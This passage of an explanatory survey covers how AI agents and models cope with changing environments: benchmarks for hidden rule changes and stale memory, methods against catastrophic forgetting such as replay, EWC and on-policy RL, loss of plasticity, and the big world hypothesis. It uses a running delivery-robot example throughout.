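Ordinary training made the model better at both kinds of task but widened the gap between them. Adding changed tasks more than doubled success under change without reducing success on the original tasks. In the last row, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, which gave the best result in the table on both kinds of task. Extra rewards for desirable patterns of labels added little. Two such schemes raised success on changed tasks to 38.0% and 38.8%, and a third lowered it to 25.1%.

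The adaptation gap can be misleading on its own, because a model that fails every task has no gap. The gap was about 29 points for both the untrained model and the trained model in the third row, but the untrained model lost 80% of its successes when the environment changed, compared with 51% for the trained one.

The training method mattered too. ECHO, a different reinforcement-learning method, reached 26.3% success on changed tasks after training on ordinary tasks alone, nearly matching GRPO trained with changed tasks. As in the OpenAgent experiments, the same generator produced the training and test changes, so the results are weaker evidence about unanticipated kinds of change. On TB-Lite, a harder set of terminal tasks, the paired training raised success under change only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

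### Hidden rules that change without warning

A broken command produces an error message, but in other situations the agent can only see that its results have become worse. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests this by requiring an agent to learn a hidden rule and then notice that the rule has changed.

In each episode, the agent handles a series of cases from a setting such as finance or manufacturing. Each case consists of several readings, and the agent picks one of four actions, ranging from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Between batches of cases, the agent can run unlimited experiments by inventing readings and observing how well each action would do. At some point, the rule changes without notice. One relevant reading stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect.

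For the robot, this would be as if the load on its back stopped affecting its crossings, the wind started affecting them, and a "wet" reading from the moisture sensor came to mean "dry". The robot would notice only if it repeated some of its old experiments or investigated why its results had become worse.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 256 such episodes. They measured *calibrated accuracy*, which gives partial credit for nearly optimal actions. Random choices score 0% and perfect ones score 100%.

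| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Correct identification of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.3% |

The score in the last column accounts for both missed changes and false reports. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor any Claude model was tested, so the 67.3% is not an upper limit for current models.

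Three variations of the test help show where the agents had difficulty. When the rule never changed, calibrated accuracy rose by an average of 6.2 points, and by as much as 14.7 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When earlier cases stayed visible, so that useful evidence accumulated without the agent having to look for it, accuracy rose by 9.4 points. When the researchers required agents to run a minimum number of experiments, accuracy fell by 2.0 points. The agents could often use good evidence but did not choose informative experiments.

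The eight models averaged only 37% accuracy, so a gain of 6.2 points still leaves most of the shortfall. The weaker models' main difficulty was learning the first rule at all, so their accuracy could not fall much when the rule changed.

The six models that had learned something lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the rule changed. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes that allowed the comparison, agents described the rule in exactly the same way before and after the change.

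Agents had particular difficulty revising the effect of a factor they had already learned. In 17.7% of episodes, an agent correctly identified which reading had dropped out and which had replaced it, but missed that the effect of another reading had reversed. The opposite error, catching the reversal but missing the replacement, occurred in only 4.1%. A robot may therefore learn to use a new wind reading but continue to interpret its moisture sensor the old way after the meaning of that sensor's readings has reversed.

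Earlier evidence can also become outdated. Qwen3.8-27B was the only model that did worse when earlier cases stayed visible. It ran far fewer experiments of its own, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on old cases without checking whether they still applied.

### Checking stored experience before using it

Many agents now keep notes from one task to the next, which makes this problem more common. *Experience Rot* (2026) studies whether agents check an environment that has changed without notice before they reuse past experience. It compares the problem to the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which people who have solved several problems with one method tend to keep using it when a simpler one becomes available.

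Memory can help or hurt an agent when the rules change. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts *stale calls*, in which an agent tries a command that stopped working after a rule change. With a persistent memory, stale calls fell from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B and from 0.93 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. They rose from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because its memory preserved outdated commands. Some models made fewer stale calls when the test became harder only because they gave up early, so a low count isn't always a good sign.

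One remedy is to store rules so that they are easy to withdraw. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that treats each rule about its environment as a hypothesis. It relies on a rule only after independent evidence has supported it, and stops when counterexamples appear. This improved performance on the tasks tested, including some where the environment changed in hidden ways. The method still depends on the agent encountering counterexamples. A robot that has stopped using a bridge, for example, won't find out that the bridge has become usable again.

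An agent can also check before it acts. According to *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), an agent with a stored solution has to choose between trusting it, checking it against the live environment and solving the problem again. Suppose the robot remembers which desk the clerk sits at, but the clerk has moved with probability q. The penalty is 19 for going to the wrong desk, 1 for calling ahead and 5 for searching for the clerk.

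| Choice | Expected cost | Best when q is |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the stored location | 19q | below 7% |
| Call ahead, and search only if the clerk has moved | 1 + 5q | between 7% and 80% |
| Search every time | 5 | above 80% |

The threshold for checking falls as the cost of a mistake rises. If the parcel contained medicine and a wrong delivery cost 1,000, calling ahead would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a move exceeded about one in 1,000. *When Nothing Announces the Change* similarly notes that an outdated answer is only wrong text, but a software agent acting on an outdated plan can send a payment to the wrong account or delete files.

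## Retraining without losing old skills or the ability to learn

Notes and memory help only while the lesson fits in a model's context. If a change lasts, the maintainer may prefer to train the lesson into the weights. The network may then lose skills it already had (*catastrophic forgetting*), and after long training it may learn new things more slowly (*loss of plasticity*).

### How new training overwrites old skills

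Forgetting happens because different skills share the same weights. Suppose the delivery robot uses two weights to predict how many steps of delay a trip will involve:

delay = w₁ × load + w₂ × headwind

On its old route, the robot always carries one crate (load 1), and a light wind blows equally often against it (0.2) and from behind (−0.2). Training on this route gave w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The owner then adds a rooftop route, where the load is 1 and the headwind is 1. The model predicts a delay of 3 steps on this route, but the actual delay is 6.

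Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. Both inputs are 1 on the roof, so both weights rise by the same amount, until they reach 3.5 and 2.5. The rooftop prediction is now correct, but predictions for the old route are about 1.5 steps too high. Changing mainly w₂ would have been better, because w₂ hardly affects the old route. But the training data contained only rooftop trips, so nothing in it favoured that solution.

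### Replay, penalties and separate modules

*Replay* mixes stored examples from the old task into the new training data. If old trips and rooftop trips count equally, training ends with weights of 2.11 and 3.78. The rooftop prediction is then 0.11 steps too low, and the typical error on the old route is 0.57 instead of 1.53.

Sometimes the old data are no longer available, for example for privacy reasons. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces them with a penalty on changes to important weights. It minimises

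L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ F_k (w_k − w_k*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, w_k* is the value of weight k after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_k, the *Fisher information*, measures how sensitive the model's old predictions are to weight k. This example uses a squared-error loss, so F_k is the average squared value of input k on the old route, which is 1 for the load and 0.04 for the wind. The penalty for changing w₁ is therefore 25 times the penalty for changing w₂ by the same amount.

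| Training on the rooftop route | w₁ | w₂ | Error on the roof | Typical error on the old route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.53 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 2.11 | 3.78 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 2.08 | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

EWC with λ = 1 gives the same weights as replay because the penalty here exactly equals the loss that the old trips would add. In a neural network, the penalty only approximates that loss, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move away from their old values.

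*Separate modules* avoid the compromise. The robot could keep 2 and 1 for the old route and use 2 and 4 for the roof, with no error on either. For language models, developers often freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. The system then needs a way to select the right module, and skills learned in one module may not help in another.

### When the old rule is false

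All these remedies assume the old skill is still correct. Suppose the bridge's success rate has fallen from 0.95 to 0.5, and the maintainer retrains the robot on equal numbers of old and new crossings. The model learns a success rate of 0.725, just above the break-even rate of 0.7, so the robot keeps using the bridge. EWC can cause the same mistake, because weights that encode the old success rate are likely to have a high F.

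The replay data should therefore leave out the old crossings but keep trips by the long route. If only the penalty per step has changed, the old trips still accurately record what happened, so the maintainer can replay them with recalculated rewards.

A lower score on an old test after retraining is evidence of forgetting only if the test's answers are still correct.

### Why on-policy reinforcement learning forgets less

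A fourth remedy is to keep the new model's behaviour close to that of the old one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to do this without an explicit penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model (Qwen 2.5) on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-arm model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, across dozens of settings, and then tested the models on skills unrelated to the task.

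With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks stayed almost unchanged as performance on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old skills.

To look for the cause, the researchers measured how far each model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Their most thorough test used a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it to report only whether a digit was odd or even, so any even digit counted as a correct answer for a 4. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The Fisher-weighted change in the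 weights, which EWC limits, accounted for 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

Reinforcement learning of this kind is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just produced. Suppose a model answers correctly in wording A 60% of the time, correctly in wording B 10% of the time and wrongly 30% of the time. Rewarding correct answers mainly removes the wrong ones, which leaves A at about 86% and B at 14%. Fine-tuning on examples that all use B would raise B to 100%. Both models are always correct, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.36 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after fine-tuning.

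Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared, and the theorem uses the opposite order from the measure that best predicted forgetting. This matters little for the digit network, where the theorem's version still accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting.

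Two further experiments support their explanation. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, so GRPO's advantage did not come from learning from mistakes. When the researchers gave the digit network supervised labels chosen to minimise KL divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily cause more forgetting. How much it causes depends on how far its examples are from what the model would already have produced.

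### Longer sequences of tasks

The result is weaker when a model learns several tasks in a row. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, which handles images and text, on five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may already have seen older ones during its original training, which would make those skills easier to retain.

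| Method | Accuracy just after each task | Accuracy after all five tasks | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Before training on the sequence, the model averaged 59.5% on the other benchmarks, so ordinary reinforcement learning also damaged skills it already had. The experiment still confirms that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which lost 22.5 points on the five tasks, compared with 10.9 for GRPO and 14.1 for GSPO.

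Luo and colleagues argue that closeness on the new task protects old skills only if the old and new tasks are similar. A model can answer chart questions almost as before and still have changed how it navigates. They prove that the loss on an old task is limited by the KL divergence measured on that task:

|old score − new score| ≤ B √(H × KL / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or parts of words) and KL is the average divergence per token. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token guarantees a loss of at most 0.1.

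GRPO can include a penalty for KL divergence on the current task. Luo and colleagues conclude from results on three model sizes that this penalty does not reliably prevent forgetting, although it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%.

CPO tries to protect old behaviour without storing old data. After each task, it adds the weights that moved furthest during that task to a protected set. During later tasks, it penalises the average absolute change in the protected weights. Protecting a random set of the same size instead greatly lowered final accuracy, to 56.2%. A squared penalty, as in EWC, gave 57.4%, because it allowed many small changes that added up. CPO's inventors built the benchmark used for these results themselves, and its five tasks are a short sequence for a model that may stay in use for years.

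### Updating deployed language models

Forgetting may also be concentrated in a small part of a language model. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different groups of weights while models learned from new text. They found that forgetting came mainly from the output weights of tokens that rarely occurred in that text. When a model trains on Korean, for example, each prediction slightly lowers the scores of English words that did not come next, and few examples raise them again.

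A one-line change to the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven stable set-ups, without reducing what the models learned. The models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. In one set-up with Korean text, combining the change with replay removed 79.8% of the forgetting. Repairing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%, so the weights have to be protected during training. The change applies to new text that leaves out much of the vocabulary, and would not help where the old and new tasks use the same words.

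The most thorough way to update a deployed model is to train a new one from scratch on old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that updates a model by reinforcement learning on replayed experience from its own deployment. It also mentions two cheaper protections against forgetting: low-rank adapters, and replay data that the model generates itself. *DYNA* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and stores new facts in an external knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The model therefore cannot lose any skill stored in its weights, but it gains only what it can look up and use.

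Evidence conflicts on whether larger models forget less when retrained. Shenfeld and colleagues cite evidence that they do, while *CLaaS* cites evidence that they forget more. The safest course is to test a sample of old skills after every update, including skills unrelated to the new data.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can keep its old skills and still become worse at learning new ones. Psychologists noticed this in small networks around 2000. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that modern methods have the same problem if training continues long enough.

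Their main test was a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks were equally difficult on average, so falling accuracy would mean the network was learning less well. A well-tuned network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it was little or no better than a linear model, the simplest kind of classifier.

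In another test, a network learned 100 image categories, five at a time, while continuing to train on all the earlier ones, so it had no chance to forget them. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The effect was most severe in a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the floor friction changed every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got progressively worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. A reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which changes its data even in a fixed environment.

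Dohare and colleagues saw two warning signs inside the networks:

- **Inactive units.** Many networks use units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If this sum is negative for every input, the unit contributes nothing and its gradient is zero, so training can't revive it directly.
- **Growing weights.** In some networks, multiplying a layer's weights by ten leaves its output unchanged. A training step of a given size then has about a tenth of its former effect.

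*SingularClip* (2026) explains that outdated statistics in the training algorithm can also contribute. Algorithms such as Adam scale each step using a running average of past gradients, and that average may not suit a new task.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces the least useful units with new ones. After each ordinary training step, it does the following in every hidden layer:

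1. Add 1 to the age of each unit.
2. Update each unit's utility, u, using its output h and its outgoing weights w: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|.
3. Count the units older than a set age, multiply this number by a small replacement rate and add the result to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds 1, select the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough to replace, and subtract 1 from the total.
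5. Give that unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, age and utility to zero.

For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 has a current contribution of 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. A new unit has no effect on the output until its outgoing weights grow. It also starts with zero utility, so without the age limit the algorithm would immediately replace it.

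With 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the algorithm replaces only about one unit every 200 steps. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity on the 100 image categories. On the simulated robot, the algorithm worked best when combined with a slight penalty on large weights. That penalty alone also helped in many tests. Several popular techniques, including Adam and normalisation, made the loss of plasticity worse.

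Later work makes the warning signs harder to interpret. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), the weights of networks evolved by random variation and selection often grew 10 to 100 times larger, yet the networks did not lose plasticity. Small weights can also be a sign of trouble. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), which tested image networks, the methods with the most inactive units ended with the smallest weights. Inactive units receive no gradient, so nothing offsets the usual shrinking of their weights during training.

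Resetting units does not always work either. The ReDo method kept the share of inactive units near zero in the reinforcement-learning experiments, but in *Load Balancing Neurons* it left 62% of units inactive, compared with 50% for ordinary training. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) instead trains networks so that signals neither grow nor shrink much as they pass through the layers. This slowed or reversed the build-up of inactive units.

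*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually, and that blending one task into the next can reduce it. A maintainer can check for the problem by training a fresh network on the same data and comparing the results. A model that needs only a few updates may show no loss.

### Plasticity in language models

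Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned and discarded the copy.

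At first, learning other languages usually made it easier to learn Vietnamese, but eventually the trend reversed in every model. The reversal came immediately after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter one. The researchers fitted the following formula for when it begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by about 77%. With the unrounded exponent, 0.8269, the formula predicts an onset after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This fits an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent problem at that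 point.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the loss did not require abrupt changes of task. Neither of the two warning signs, average weight and inactive units, explained the timing of the loss. The average weight of the 106-million-parameter model fell for twelve cycles while its learning was getting worse, and the 12-million-parameter model kept deteriorating without any further rise in inactive units.

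The effect was small, a few percent or less in the larger models, and differences between languages often hid it. The 7-billion-parameter prediction extrapolates to a model 22 times the size of the largest one tested. The study is good evidence that scale delays the problem, but weak evidence about how much the problem would hurt a current model that receives occasional updates.

### Relearning after one sudden change

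Many deployed agents instead face a single change that leaves most of what they know correct. Balloch's experiments measured how quickly agents recover from such changes. One of the agents, WorldCloner, combines an ordinary neural policy with a set of readable rules about the environment. Each rule states the conditions under which an action has a certain effect, such as "using the yellow key at the door unlocks it".

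When a rule makes a wrong prediction twice in a row, WorldCloner flags a change and starts learning again. It corrects or splits the rules that conflict with its observations and leaves the others alone. The policy then trains on a 60 to 40 mix of real experience and experience simulated with the corrected rules. For example, after a yellow key stops opening a door, the policy can repeatedly reach the locked door in simulation and learn to try something else.

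The table compares WorldCloner with PPO, which has no model of the environment, and DreamerV2, which learns a neural one. It shows how many steps each agent took to get within 5% of its final performance after the change.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
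| Lava becomes deadly, which closes a shortcut | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner recovered faster than PPO in all three cases. DreamerV2 recovered fastest from the change of key, but needed 382 million policy updates, compared with WorldCloner's 1.6 million. These are averages of only three runs in a tiny grid world, and WorldCloner received the positions and colours of objects as ready-made symbols. The agents also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much time the old rules saved.

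Balloch also compared plain PPO with ten versions that explored differently, to test how an agent should explore after a change. Two kinds of exploration worked best overall. One added randomness to the network's weights, and the other rewarded the agent for visiting a wide variety of states. With the added randomness, the agent adapted to the new key in 0.97 million steps, compared with 1.5 million for plain PPO. When a simulated walking robot's thighs became longer, the same method cut the time from 3.4 to 1.7 million steps. These figures include only runs that eventually succeeded.

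Curiosity was less useful. When lava became deadly, a method that rewards surprising results of the agent's own actions took 7.6 million steps to adapt, compared with 2.6 million for plain PPO. Balloch suggests that such a method may steer the agent away from changes it did not cause. But random weights worked poorly for finding the new shortcut across safe lava, where no drop in performance prompted the agent to explore.

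Even the fastest of these recoveries took tens of thousands of steps, so Langley's objection still applies. A physical robot would need a simulator, and someone would have to update the simulator to match the change.

### The big world hypothesis

An agent may need to keep learning even after it has adapted to a change. Javed and Sutton (2024) proposed the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. If so, an agent may be too small to store the best policy for every situation. It should then keep *tracking*, adjusting an approximate solution to suit its current circumstances, instead of *converging* on one fixed solution.

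Suppose the bridge succeeds with probability 0.95 in the dry season and 0.5 in the wet season, each season lasts 1,000 deliveries, and the robot can store the name of only one route. If it never switches routes, its best choice is the bridge, with an average value of 6.5. If it switches each season, taking 20 deliveries to do so, it averages 8.4. A robot with enough memory to store a route for each season averages 8.5 without any further learning. Tracking therefore helps the robot with less memory, even though the overall pattern never changes.

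*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that building a larger agent does not remove its limits, because the agent is part of its environment. The paper considers environments that can carry out any computation and in which each part changes according to the same local rule. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a finite pattern. However large it is, there is always more world outside it, and some behaviour it cannot produce.

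They then define a quantity called *interactivity*, which measures how well an agent keeps adapting:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, here the agent's future inputs and outputs. The second term is this length when the program can also use the agent's past. An agent that repeats one action scores close to zero because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from experience.

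K cannot be computed in general, so the working version of the score compares the prediction errors of a predictor that stops learning now with those of one that continues. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

This result depends heavily on the objective. If the predictor stops learning, the two sets of errors are identical and the score is zero by definition. The delivery robot earns rewards for delivering parcels, not for interactivity, so it could stop learning if its policy already covered every change that affects its choice of route. The paper therefore gives a precise example of a task that never ends, but doesn't prove that ordinary tasks are like this.

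Its experiment also connects the hypothesis with loss of plasticity. The agents observed only their own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that was new but learnable. Deep networks with standard nonlinear units soon collapsed, while deep linear networks kept going, and larger ones did better. The result suggests that standard networks would struggle in a world that requires endless tracking. Linear networks are not a general replacement, because they can represent much less.

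### The case for few weight updates

The opposing view is that large models with long contexts will rarely need new weights. A bigger model can store responses to more situations, like the robot with a route for each season, and can tell from its context which situation it is in. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support this view, since models with fixed weights learned the rules of unfamiliar games almost perfectly once they could keep their earlier reasoning. A fixed model also can't lose plasticity or forget anything stored in its weights, and its owner can delete an outdated note from its context more easily than train out an outdated behavior.

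But those games were short and their rules did not change. When hidden rules changed in AdaExploreBench, the models tested often kept following the old ones. Some skills are also hard to write down. A robot arm may need thousands of small corrections to handle a worn gripper, and a written summary of them might be of little use. Rereading a 100,000-token record before each of 10,000 tasks also means processing a billion tokens, unless the system can reuse earlier computation.

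Developers who keep a deployed model fixed still replace it with a newly trained one from time to time, so the disagreement is over how long a fixed model can last between replacements. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model the same stream of changing work for several months, with the same computing budget. One copy would only keep notes, while the other would also update its weights. If the first kept up with the second on everything except physical skills, most owners of language models could do without continual training. If it gradually fell behind on ordinary office work as well, the big world hypothesis would matter in practice even for the largest models.
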